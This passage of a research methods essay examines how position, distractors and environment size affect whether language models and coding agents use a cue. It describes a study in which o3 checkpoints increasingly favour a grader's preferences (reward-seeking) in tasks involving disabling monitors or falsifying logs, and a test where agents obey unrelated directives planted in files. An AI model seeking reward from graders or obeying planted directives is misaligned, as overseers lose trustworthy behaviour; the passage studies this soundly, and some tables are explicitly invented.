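The differences were not statistically significant, but the study could rule out only effects larger than about 6 percentage points. A 250-line file is also probably only a few thousand tokens long, so the rule moved only a short distance relative to the length of everything the agent read in a session.

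The order of steps seemed to matter more. With each further function the agent wrote in a session, the odds that it included the comment fell by 5.6 percent on average. At a constant rate, ten functions would multiply the odds by 0.944¹⁰ = 0.56, but the actual decline was uneven and varied by task. The odds fell by 17 percent per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard and showed no overall downward trend when it added a login system.

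McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and says it needs independent replication. Each new function also adds text, so order and distance changed together. The coding agent in the running example should therefore write the function for active customers at the same step in every run.

### A constraint that matters later

McMillan's rule applied to every function, but many constraints matter only at one later moment. Zhang and colleagues built TriggerBench to test whether a model remembers such a constraint when an innocent-looking message makes it relevant. In one conversation, a developer mentions disabling the check that lets only administrators delete users. After some other discussion, the developer asks the model to push the software to production, and the model should warn that the check is still off.

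The benchmark has 1,265 tasks based on 488 scenarios. To keep the trigger from pointing to the constraint, the researchers wrote the conversation between the constraint and the trigger on a related topic but left out the risk. In the category about objects and other changing circumstances, such as a cello left in a taxi's boot, the constraint's average cosine similarity was 0.480 with the trigger and 0.475 with the intervening conversation, so similarity in meaning gave the model almost no help in finding the constraint.

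Scenarios were discarded if GPT-4.1 could guess the right reminder from the trigger alone, or if it failed to give that reminder with only the constraint and trigger in the prompt. The second check works like a stated-fact control, because it shows that the model can connect the constraint to the trigger when the prompt contains nothing else.

The conversations in the main test averaged about 2,500 tokens. In some versions, the trigger message also contained an unrelated request. In others, the risk no longer applied and the model should not have mentioned it.

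| Model | Gave the reminder | Gave it despite an unrelated request | Correctly gave no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8% | 13.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 almost never missed a risk, but it also gave reminders in more than half of the cases where the risk no longer applied. The system prompt told all the models to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines and rules about to be broken, so the reminder rates probably overstate how often the models would have spoken up without that instruction.

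GPT-4o correctly answered direct questions, such as where the cello was, at least 98 percent of the time, even at 100,000 tokens. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90 percent, when the context held only the constraint and trigger, to under 40 percent. The model could still find the constraint when asked, but the trigger often didn't prompt it to. Distance and total length increased together in this test, so the results don't show how much of the decline was due to position.

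Performance stayed at about 90 percent in the category where triggers repeat words from the constraint, such as an order for an 85-dollar sushi platter after the user has set a 50-dollar limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shared words, but an obvious breach of a spending limit may also be easier to recognize than a forgotten cello.

The content between the constraint and the trigger may matter, as well as the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues inserted a competition mathematics problem there and kept the model's full reasoning in the prompt. When the reasoning was 30,000 to 50,000 tokens long, the model gave 47.1 percent of the reminders after solving the problem and 37.8 percent after failing to solve it. They call the difference robust, but a simple comparison of the two proportions gives p ≈ 0.07, and many of the runs share the same 30 problems.

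Models also did better when they wrote their own reply to the constraint instead of reading one prepared in advance. This matters for agents because they often comment on what they have just read. If the coding agent writes "the notes mention the Clarity Act" after opening the file, it adds a second cue closer to the decision.

One memory system in the study copied important facts into the system prompt, where they were always visible. GPT-4.1's reminder rate, averaged over triggers with and without an unrelated request, rose from 55.0 to 64.6 percent, but its rate of correctly giving no reminder fell from 76.8 to 54.7 percent. These changes can't be attributed to position alone, because the system also changed the facts' source and wording and gave the model selected memories instead of the whole conversation.

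### Finding a passage without using it

A model may also find a distant passage easily without the passage changing its decision. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with familiar expressions. "Riley spilled the beans" normally means that Riley revealed a secret, but the literal meaning was correct if the document began by describing a warehouse full of dried beans. Up to about 128,000 tokens of neutral text separated the description from the sentence.

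The researchers asked each model which scene the document described, what the sentence meant, and what it meant without the description. They then counted how often the description corrected the model's default interpretation when that interpretation was wrong.

DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the scene in 98.9 percent of these cases but corrected its interpretation in only 80.6 percent. Four other models had smaller gaps, while Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 scored 100 percent on both measures. After correction for multiple tests, only DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was statistically significant. That gap remained when the model had to answer both questions in one response.

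In a small pilot with Qwen3.6-35B, the position of the description varied while the ambiguous sentence stayed at the end. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct interpretations among cases where the model identified the scene. The second is the share of wrong defaults that the description corrected.

| Length of neutral text | Description at the start | In the middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
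| 8K tokens | 95% / 90% | 85% / 70% | 95% / 90% |
| 32K | 95% / 90% | 85% / 70% | 85% / 70% |
| 64K | 85% / 70% | 84% / 60% | 84% / 60% |

Each cell has only 20 cases, so the difference between 95 and 85 percent is two answers. He and colleagues do not claim a general position effect. Late descriptions, which were closer to the decision, did no better than early ones at any length.

### Moving the cue while the fact stays in the weights

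All these studies put the decisive information in the prompt. Liu and colleagues changed where the answer appeared, McMillan changed where the full rule appeared, and TriggerBench and *MWE-ECL* measured whether models used something they had read earlier. They don't show what happens when an experimenter moves only a cue that points to a fact the model learned in training.

The running example can test this, provided that the agent again knows from its training and the workspace that the Act applies. The release notes contain 401 short notices, about 20,000 tokens in total, and say that a build tool lists them in random order. One of them is "This service falls under the Digital Code Clarity Act." The experiment would have these conditions:

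| Condition | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The sentence is the 2nd, 201st or 400th notice | All the text, and the step at which the agent reads it |
| Steps | The 20,000 tokens between the notes and the function arrive in two tool results or eight | The sentence's place and its distance in tokens |
| Source | The sentence is in the system prompt, the user's message, the notes or a command's output | Its wording |
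| Full statement | The sentence adds "which requires explicit for-loops" and moves through the same three places | The other notices |

The two copies with opposite beliefs and the no-belief control all go through these conditions. To fix the order of steps, the experimenter can have the model continue from a prepared record of the earlier steps. The record should contain no comment about the Act, for the reason that TriggerBench's written replies suggest. But the agent then no longer chooses which files to open, so the experiment can't measure whether position affects that choice.

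The full-statement condition shows whether the agent can find and follow the sentence in each position. The loop rates below are invented.

| Place of the sentence | Copy taught loops | Copy taught comprehensions | Contrastive gap | No-belief control | No-belief control, full statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 62% | 24% | 1.64 | 40% | 90% |
| 201st | 46% | 35% | 0.46 | 40% | 88% |
| 400th | 58% | 27% | 1.32 | 40% | 91% |

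The control model follows the full statement almost equally often wherever it appears, so it can find a sentence in the middle of the notes. The trained copies respond much less to the Act's name there, which suggests that they often don't connect the name with the requirement, rather than that they miss the sentence. The comparison isn't perfect, because the word "for-loops" in the longer sentence matches the coding task and may help the agent find it.

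### How clean a change of position is

Moving a sentence within a file is one of the cleaner ways to vary how noticeable it is, because its wording and the facts it gives the agent stay the same. The experimenter has to keep the total length constant, which is easy to do by swapping the sentence with another notice of equal length.

The neighbouring text also needs balancing, because a sentence about the Act may seem more important next to a security warning than next to a note about button colours. The experimenter can rotate the other notices so that each appears next to the sentence equally often at every position tested. Placing the sentence 2nd or 400th, instead of first or last, gives it a neighbour on both sides.

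The earlier test with exempt code can help detect a habit of treating some places as more important. Changing the source requires a separate experiment, with a stated-fact control for each source, because the source directly affects whether the agent believes the sentence and thinks it matters.

The effect may also be small, as in McMillan's file. An experimenter would need about 1,470 independent runs at each position to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 65 to 60 percent at the 5 percent significance level.

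## Distractors: how many and of what kind

The experimenter can also leave the sentence about the Digital Code Clarity Act where it is and change the notices around it. A distractor is material in the prompt or environment that doesn't affect which action is right but competes with the cue for the agent's attention. Other notices may make the agent less likely to think of the Act, but some also give it a reason to write different code.

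### Four kinds of competing material

| Kind | Example in the release notes | Does the Act still settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Inert filler | This service writes its logs in UTC. | Yes |
| Same topic | This service falls under the Coastal Shipping Fees Act. | Yes |
| Cue to a different belief | This service follows idiomatic Python style. | Only if the agent puts the law above style |
| Different action | Build lists with comprehensions. | Only if the agent puts the law above the notes |

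The time zone of the logs and a law on shipping fees are irrelevant to how anyone should build a list, so the Act is as relevant as before. The line about idiomatic style is different because a model has probably learned that Python programmers like comprehensions for simple lists. An agent that recalls both the custom and the Act has to weigh them, and it may write a comprehension even though it remembers the Act. A direct request for comprehensions has the same effect, but stronger. Only the first two kinds are strictly distractors, and the others are competing reasons.

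Comparing the two copies with opposite beliefs doesn't solve this problem. If the request makes both copies write comprehensions almost every time, the contrastive gap shrinks towards zero, just as it would if neither copy had recalled the Act.

Even same-topic notices need care, because eight notices about laws may suggest that the company takes compliance seriously, which would make the Act seem more important.

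### One irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the classic experiment, though the models it tested are now very old. The researchers built a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant sentences, one at a time, to 100 school arithmetic problems. One such sentence might give the shoe size of somebody's neighbour. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with a worked example, solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the altered ones. It solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every irrelevant sentence that the researchers tried.

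Accuracy was 63.1 percent when the distractor sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7 percent when it was on another. It was 68.3 percent when the sentence mentioned a character from the problem and 76.6 percent when it used a new name. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy to 77.8 percent.

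### Number of distractors and depth of reasoning

GSM-DC, a later test, varies the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated each problem from a graph of quantities, such as the numbers of supermarkets on several campuses. They marked the quantities needed for the answer, then added 1 to 15 others that a solver could calculate but didn't need. Solutions were two to five steps long, and there were 100 problems for each combination of solution length and number of distractors. The researchers tested six models and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

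At five steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent. Yang and colleagues report that the error rate roughly follows a power law,

E ∝ m^δ,

where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from about 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five.

The second exponent is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. With δ = 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49 = 3.8. But Grok's error rate rose from 57 to 81 percent, a factor of only 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. The fit may use a different measure of error or a narrower range. An increasing power law can't hold indefinitely for an error rate, since the rate can't exceed 100 percent.

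The larger losses on longer problems are better supported, but they could occur even if distractors did no more harm per step on those problems. Suppose extra distractors reduce the chance of getting any one step right from 95 to 90 percent. The chance of solving a two-step problem then falls from 90 to 81 percent, and that of solving a five-step problem from 77 to 59 percent. The running example has the advantage of limiting this compounding, because the agent has little left to work out once it has recalled the Act.

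Each added distractor also makes the problem longer, so GSM-DC can't separate the number of distractors from length.

### Replacing filler with distractors

In a fixed-length design, each distractor replaces an equal amount of filler. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models a question, one passage with the answer, and enough other passages to reach a set length. The other passages were either filler (a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky) or "hard" distractors (Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer). The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one set of questions.

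| Share of hard distractors | 4K tokens | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 89.0% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| 100% | 82.5% | 73.5% | 62.0% |

At 128,000 tokens, 58 percent of the total decline came from the first tenth of the distractors. Gao and colleagues found this early drop in most of their combinations of model, length and dataset. It does not appear in the 4,000-token column, but each cell has 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

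The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of passages. The passages were 100 to 150 tokens long, so a tenth of the longest prompt is about 100 passages, while the entire shortest prompt holds only about 30. Eight distracting notices in a small workspace are therefore far fewer than the distractors in the first 10 percent of the longest prompt.

Gao and colleagues explain the early drop by competition for attention. Let p be the share of hard distractors, and let k be how many times more attention a hard distractor draws than filler of the same length. If the other passages take up most of the attention, the share left for the right passage is proportional to

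1 / (1 + p(k − 1)).

In measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B, k averaged about 340. At that value, the first 1 percent of hard distractors would cut attention to the right passage by 77 percent, leaving little for later ones to remove. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points with that 1 percent, so the model can evidently lose much of its attention to the right passage before it fails. Gao and colleagues also tried to sharpen the model's attention as it ran, which should have favoured the right passage, but accuracy fell. They suspect that the change disturbed a model trained without it.

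Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured attention and errors in the same runs. Five small models had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96 percent accurate in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same format replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 tokens and above. Attention to the right statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the models' losses in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance hardly changed until that attention fell to about 0.35, then declined steeply. Liu did not manipulate attention, so the link between attention and performance is a correlation.

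Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In the shorter prompts, accuracy was between 97 and 100 percent without any such statement and between 25 and 52 percent with at least one. The number of distractors that shared only the format explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation.

This is strong evidence that the kind of competing text matters more than the amount. But the competing text here isn't strictly a distractor, because if the prompt gives two codes for the river and doesn't mark either as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. The equivalent for the coding agent would be a second notice saying that the Act doesn't apply.

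Two other studies support the distinction between content and length. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, kept length and the position of the relevant information constant, and found that models still did worse when the prompt contained more documents. In *Back to the Question* (2026), five distracting images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2.

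However, the type of surrounding text doesn't always matter. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about graphs in very long prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 41 and 50 percent with five types of surrounding text, and Qwen3.5-35B scored between 38 and 46 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash varied more, from 72 to 88 percent, but no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The types included essays, code and Wikipedia text, which may all have served only as filler when the question was about a graph.

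### Competition or a longer search

Distractors could do harm by drawing attention away from the cue or by giving the agent more to examine before it finds what it needs. In a simple model of competition, each distractor draws r times as much attention as the cue, so m distractors leave the cue with 1/(1 + rm) of the total. In a simple model of search, each distractor misleads the agent with probability e, so the agent succeeds with probability (1 − e)^m. The table uses r = 0.25 and e = 0.1.

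| Distractors | Attention left for the cue | Chance that the search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 81% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% |
| 8 | 33% | 43% |

Under competition, the first two distractors caused a drop of 33 points and the last four a drop of 17. Under search, the drops were 19 and 23 points. The early drop and plateau that Gao and colleagues found therefore look more like competition. A power law with an exponent below 1 also means that early distractors do the most harm, but the fit in GSM-DC is too uncertain to say much about the mechanism.

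The shape of the curve is weak evidence on its own, because a threshold like Liu's could keep performance flat at first even if attention fell immediately. A better test keeps the number of distractors fixed and changes their similarity to the cue. Similarity should affect performance a great deal if distractors compete with the cue for attention, and less if the agent has to check every notice anyway.

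### Distractors in agent tasks

An agent that follows one notice doesn't necessarily ignore another. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. They moved a necessary detail from the user's request to a file or program output that the agent would probably read, and put an unrelated directive beside it, such as an instruction to create a marker file. They ran the test three times on each of ten agents.

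GPT-5.5 solved 85 percent of the tasks when it had seen the necessary detail, the highest of the ten models, but it ignored the unrelated directive only 27 percent of the time. The figures were 77 and 94 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and 75 and 12 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main failure was that agents used the detail but also followed the directive, so an agent can act on a distractor and still use the cue.

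Each task had one directive, so these rates don't form a dose-response curve. *CreativityBench* (2026) does vary the number of distractors. Agents had to find an object they could repurpose as a tool among 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractors. When the distractors had different uses from the right object, performance fell steadily as their number grew. When they had similar uses, agents did better overall, and performance fell at first but partly recovered at nine distractors. The paper suggests that similar objects can guide a model's reasoning.

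In *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a coordinating agent assigned industrial maintenance work to other agents. Adding ten irrelevant agents to the options lowered GPT-4.1's task completion from 52 to 48 percent over 99 scenarios but raised Llama 4 Maverick's from 46 to 48 percent. Both changes are small and may be noise.

Using tools can also lower accuracy more than distractors do. In *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini reasoning directly scored 93.2 percent on the base version of a set of arithmetic problems and 89.2 to 91.0 percent on four variants. With tools, it scored 75.4 percent on the base version and 76.0 to 77.8 percent on the variants. An experimenter who compared tool use with direct reasoning only on the distracting variants might attribute the gap to the distractors, even though there is also a gap on the base version.

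### When the fact is in the weights

Most of the evidence so far concerns information in the prompt, but Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested facts from training in *The Intrusion Pathway*, using five older open-weight models. They put a sentence in front of an incomplete statement and measured how the model's score for the correct next word changed. The score is a logit, so when it falls by 1.1, the word becomes a third as likely relative to any word whose score stays the same. The table shows their example, in which the model completes "The capital of Germany is".

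| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

Sentences on the same topic did the most damage in GSM-IC, but here one helped, and unrelated sentences did harm. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about Russian in Russia it shifted towards "Spanish". The extra sentence may have clarified what kind of answer was wanted, so the improvement isn't necessarily better recall. Irrelevant text lowered the score for the right answer by a small but statistically significant amount, except in the instruction-tuned version of the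 model.

Kukreja and colleagues found that the irrelevant sentence left the model's internal information about the subject intact. Accuracy fell partly because a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, contributed less support for the right answer when they attended to that sentence. Preventing about ten of these heads from attending to it recovered an average of 57 percent of the lost accuracy across four other tasks, including GSM-IC and GSM-DC. The researchers had chosen the heads using questions about trained facts, so distraction seems to work in partly the same way whether the information is in the weights or the prompt.

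For the coding agent, a notice about another European law could draw attention away from the sentence about the Act, or it could remind the agent to think about what laws require. The experimenter therefore can't assume that adding notices on the same topic makes the sentence less noticeable.

### Eight notices in a workspace of constant size

Suppose the release notes contain 41 notices of 50 tokens each. The sentence about the Act is always the 21st, and the other 40 notices are in random order. In those 40 places, the experimenter replaces filler with notices about invented laws on subjects such as packaging and shipping fees.

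| Distracting notices | Filler notices | Notice about the Act | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 2,050 |
| 2 | 38 | 1 | 2,050 |
| 4 | 36 | 1 | 2,050 |
| 8 | 32 | 1 | 2,050 |

Half of the distractors go before the Act and half after it, at the same distances in every set of notes. The version with four distractors includes the two from the smaller version, and the version with eight includes those four, so that a change in results between doses can't come from an unusual choice of laws. *MUDDLE* (2026) nests its random documents the same way. It also uses each distracting document in two roles, as a same-topic distractor for one question and as an unrelated one for others, so that differences in style and length aren't mistaken for an effect of topic. An experimenter with several invented laws and several tasks could also reuse distractors in both roles.

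All the notices should be in one file. If each had its own file, adding distractors might lead the agent to open more files, which would also change the number of steps.

The invented results below include two possible outcomes for the stated-fact control, which uses the copy taught loops.

| Distracting notices | Copy taught loops | Copy taught comprehensions | Contrastive gap | Fact stated, outcome A | Fact stated, outcome B |
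|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 24% | 1.64 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 30% | 1.05 | 90% | 85% |
| 4 | 51% | 33% | 0.75 | 91% | 79% |
| 8 | 48% | 35% | 0.54 | 90% | 72% |

In outcome A, the agent follows the stated rule just as often no matter how many laws the notes mention. The smaller gap probably means that the agent notices the sentence or recalls the requirement less often, so the distractors have lowered the cue's salience. In outcome B, the agent follows the rule less often even when told it. The extra notices have made the task harder or made this law seem less important.

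The stage calculation used earlier for the plain and obscure cues shows how much this matters. If the no-belief control writes loops 40 percent of the time at every dose, the estimated chance that the agent notices the cue and recalls the requirement falls from 43 to 16 percent in outcome A and from 43 to 25 percent in outcome B.

### Whether distractors isolate salience

Adding distractors changes only salience if performance on the stated-fact control stays the same, and the arithmetic studies suggest that it often won't. The problems in GSM-IC are a few sentences long and contain every fact the solver needs, much like a stated-fact control, yet adding one irrelevant sentence lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy by more than 20 points. In some of the errors, the model calculated with the irrelevant number, which is a failure to use the right information after reading it.

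Training doesn't always remove the extra difficulty either. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on problems without distractors, then tested it on problems with them. Of the solutions that used the right quantities, 13 percent contained an arithmetic error, compared with 2 percent after training on problems with distractors. They conclude that irrelevant material disrupts the arithmetic as well as the choice of quantities.

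Mavali and colleagues come closest to controlling for difficulty in agent tasks. They measured the use of the necessary detail only on tasks that the same agent could solve with the full instruction. But the runs with the full instruction contained no distractor, so they show that the agent could do the task, but not whether the distractor made it harder. Testing that would require runs that give the agent the full instruction and keep the distractor in the file.

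The running example has a better chance of passing this check because writing a loop is easy. The safest version replaces inert filler with a few same-topic notices and repeats the stated-fact and no-belief controls at every dose. Notices that favour comprehensions belong in a separate experiment on how the agent weighs competing reasons.

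## Size of the environment and length of the task

The distractor experiment keeps the release notes at about 2,000 tokens. A coding agent in a company's codebase may read far more and take dozens of steps before it writes the function for active customers. It may recall implanted facts less often under those conditions. Højmark and colleagues changed the standard recipe to make their facts easier to recall, but recall stayed low in some of their environments.

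### Recall in different environments

The researchers tested the o3 checkpoints on 14 sets of coding tasks. In Short Python Tasks, the model answers one of 100 simple requests, such as a function that returns the names of all administrators. In Agentic Coding, it works as an agent on 133 practice exercises from the website Exercism. Most of the other sets combine a little code with a conflict, such as pressure to disable a monitor.

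Højmark and colleagues added ten of the conflict sets because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. But the checkpoints mentioned the implanted facts much less often there than in Short Python Tasks. On the four original sets, nearly all the mentions were about the grader.

The researchers checked the growing gap by filtering samples for correct recall, and the same filter allows a rough comparison between environments. The table gives the number of pairs of authorities, out of six, for which both the earliest and the latest checkpoint produced samples that passed the filter.

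| Set of tasks | What the model does | Pairs with correct recall at both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | Writes one short function | 6 of 6 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | Answers a moral dilemma and writes code for it | 6 of 6 |
| Log Falsification Coding | Files a safety report for an airline that breaks the limits | 5 of 6 |
| Oversight Subversion Coding | Chooses drone routes and could disable a monitor | 4 of 6 |
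| Broken Promises Coding | Needs a tool that it must promise not to use | 3 of 6 |
| Bash Tool Coding | Works through a queue of small tasks before a shutdown | 0 of 6 |
| Agentic Coding | Solves programming exercises as an agent | 0 of 6 |

Each pair has about 1,800 samples per checkpoint, so a few samples can decide whether it counts. A pair also fails if the early checkpoint is the only one that never recalled anything. Still, Agentic Coding and Short Python Tasks are at opposite ends of the table, though both are ordinary programming.

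Size can't be the whole explanation, because recall also varied within a single environment. On Broken Promises Coding, Kimi K2.5 reasoned about its implanted facts in roughly 12 percent of samples when the facts concerned comprehensions, about 1 percent when they concerned error handling, and almost never when they concerned quotation marks. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that other environments may contain cues that bring error handling to mind, or that something in this one suppresses it, but neither idea explains why only Kimi showed the pattern.

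The facts can have an effect even when the rate of mentions is low. In one set, the model fills in a survey about its own drives by writing a Python function. None of that set's six pairs passed the filter, yet the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents, with a posterior probability of at least 0.999 for each.

The growth was weaker on Agentic Coding and Ethical-Dilemma Coding. Højmark and colleagues suggest that these environments may elicit less reward-seeking, or that quirks of the synthetic documents make the facts harder to recall in them. On Ethical-Dilemma Coding, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was 0.17 over all samples but 0.80 among samples with correct recall. This fits the second suggestion, though keeping only samples with correct recall leaves few of them, so the estimate is noisy.

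They also checked whether longer reasoning explains why later checkpoints recall more. They pooled the samples from the ten added sets and divided them into five equal groups by number of reasoning tokens. In the group with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned the implanted facts in about 11 percent of samples and the early one in about 1 percent, so the late checkpoint recalled more even at a similar length.

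This comparison doesn't show whether making a model reason for longer would raise its recall, because the researchers did not control how long the model reasoned. A model that recalls a fact may write more because it then discusses the fact, and a hard task may lengthen the reasoning without helping the model recall the fact. Researchers could answer the question by randomly assigning different reasoning budgets for the same task.

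### What grows with an environment

Short Python Tasks and Agentic Coding differ in almost everything that people mean by the size of an environment.

| Part of environment size | Short Python Tasks | Agentic Coding | What a larger value can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the decision | A sentence or two | Instructions, code and tool results | Noticing the cue, and using it afterwards |
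| Files | None | The files of the exercise | Whether the agent ever sees the cue |
| Tools | None | Tools for working on the code | How many choices compete for attention |
| Steps before the decision | None | Usually several | How far the agent is into a plan |
| Competing goals | Answer the request | Produce a complete working solution | How much weight the fact gets |
| Difficulty of the main task | Low | Higher, and different for each exercise | How much of the reasoning goes to the task |

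If an implanted fact comes up less often in Agentic Coding, any of these could be the cause. The requests in Short Python Tasks also leave little to think about except how to write the code, and Højmark and colleagues wrote each one to offer all three style choices. The comparison shows that results from short tasks may not carry over to agents, but it can't show that a larger environment makes a cue less salient.

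### Length when the model can repeat every word

The number of tokens is the easiest part to isolate. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question, then put filler between them. For a school arithmetic problem, for example, the evidence was the description with its worked steps, and the question followed thousands of tokens later. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, counting only exact matches as correct.

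With the prompt extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, as many as with the short versions, but its accuracy at answering them dropped by 24.2 percent. Much of the loss across the tasks came within the first 7,000 tokens.

That test used essays as filler, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. The table gives results for three models that are now old.

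| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Change with 30,000 spaces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 87.8% | −7.0 points |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice | 82.4% | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5, arithmetic | 95.3% | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5, multiple choice | 82.2% | −67.6 |
| Gemini, arithmetic | 83.2% | +6.2 |
| Gemini, multiple choice | 81.9% | −3.9 |

Apart from one collapse, these effects are modest, and one is an improvement. The paper's example of the problem is more striking than most of the averages. After 25,000 spaces, a model correctly repeats that x₁ is 100 and x₂ equals x₁, works out that x₂ is 100, then concludes that x₂ is unknown.

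A model that can recite a problem perfectly might still attend to it less when solving it. Du and colleagues tested this by masking the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question while the distance between them stayed long. Performance fell by a similar amount to when the filler was visible, so competition from the filler can't explain the loss. Performance also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question.

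This evidence concerns information in the prompt, where length seems to make some tasks harder even if nothing competes with the relevant text. An experimenter who adds blank material to a coding agent's workspace may therefore change how hard the task is as well as how noticeable the cue is. But GPT-4o and Gemini did no worse when they had to add three numbers from a list of 50, even with 30,000 spaces in between. Writing a loop is similarly easy, so the added length should make little difference to difficulty in the running example.

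### More to read and more to do

Adding material to an agent's environment usually adds work too. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) enlarged the environments of 15 tasks without changing the instructions. They measured size as the total number of tokens in the tool results an agent would need to read. In one task, the agent collects exam details from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. Each figure below is the success rate over 75 runs.

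| Model | 8K tokens | 32K | 96K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 45.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 72.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 2.7% |

In the exam task, a larger environment has more courses, and so more exams to find and enter. Zeng and colleagues describe varying the environment's size as isolating the effect of context length, but it also changes the amount of work. A run succeeds only if the final result is entirely correct. An agent that handled each exam correctly 99 percent of the time would complete a list of 5 exams in 95 percent of runs and a list of 50 in 61 percent, even if context length had no effect on its attention. Some of the decline is therefore probably due to the extra work.

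Most of the agents also made more tool calls as the environment grew, but only up to about 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, they read a shrinking share of the environment. This matters when placing a cue in a large workspace, because an agent can't respond to a cue it never reads. Suppose a coding agent opens eight files at random, whatever the size of the workspace. It would open the release notes 80 percent of the time among ten files and 8 percent of the time among a hundred. Real agents choose files by name and purpose, so the drop would be smaller.

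The largest environments also exceeded some models' context limits. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts 200,000 tokens, and the test software deleted the oldest text when a run went beyond a model's limit. In a cue experiment, that could remove the release notes from the prompt before the agent reached the function. The agent would then appear to have forgotten a cue that was no longer in its prompt.

Some benchmarks let the experimenter vary each part of a task separately. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has one setting for the number of hidden slots, which determines how long the task is, and another for the number of decoys. The performance of 13 models fell as either number grew. *AgentLongBench* (2026) varies how dense or wordy the records of an agent's tool use are. Both benchmarks measure task success, not whether an agent uses an implanted belief, but a cue experiment could use the same kind of separate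 settings.

### Locking in on the task

Recall is low in some environments, possibly because a model working on an agentic or difficult coding task focuses on the work and never pauses to think about the facts it learned. This explanation is an intuition of the o3 experimenters, who haven't tested it.

Models can apparently overlook information even when it is in a single short request rather than a large environment. When Højmark and colleagues added the authorities' preferences to the requests in Short Python Tasks, models frequently wrote the code without considering the preferences, unless an instruction told them to reason about each authority. The version without that instruction also described the grader's preference slightly differently, so the instruction may not account for all of the difference.

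The best evidence from agents comes from *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 400 moments from recorded runs in three simulated environments: a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). At each moment, they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. They told the model it could either act or ask the user a question, and sampled ten responses per moment. The table shows how often three of the five models tested acted.

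| Model | Household | Laboratory | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
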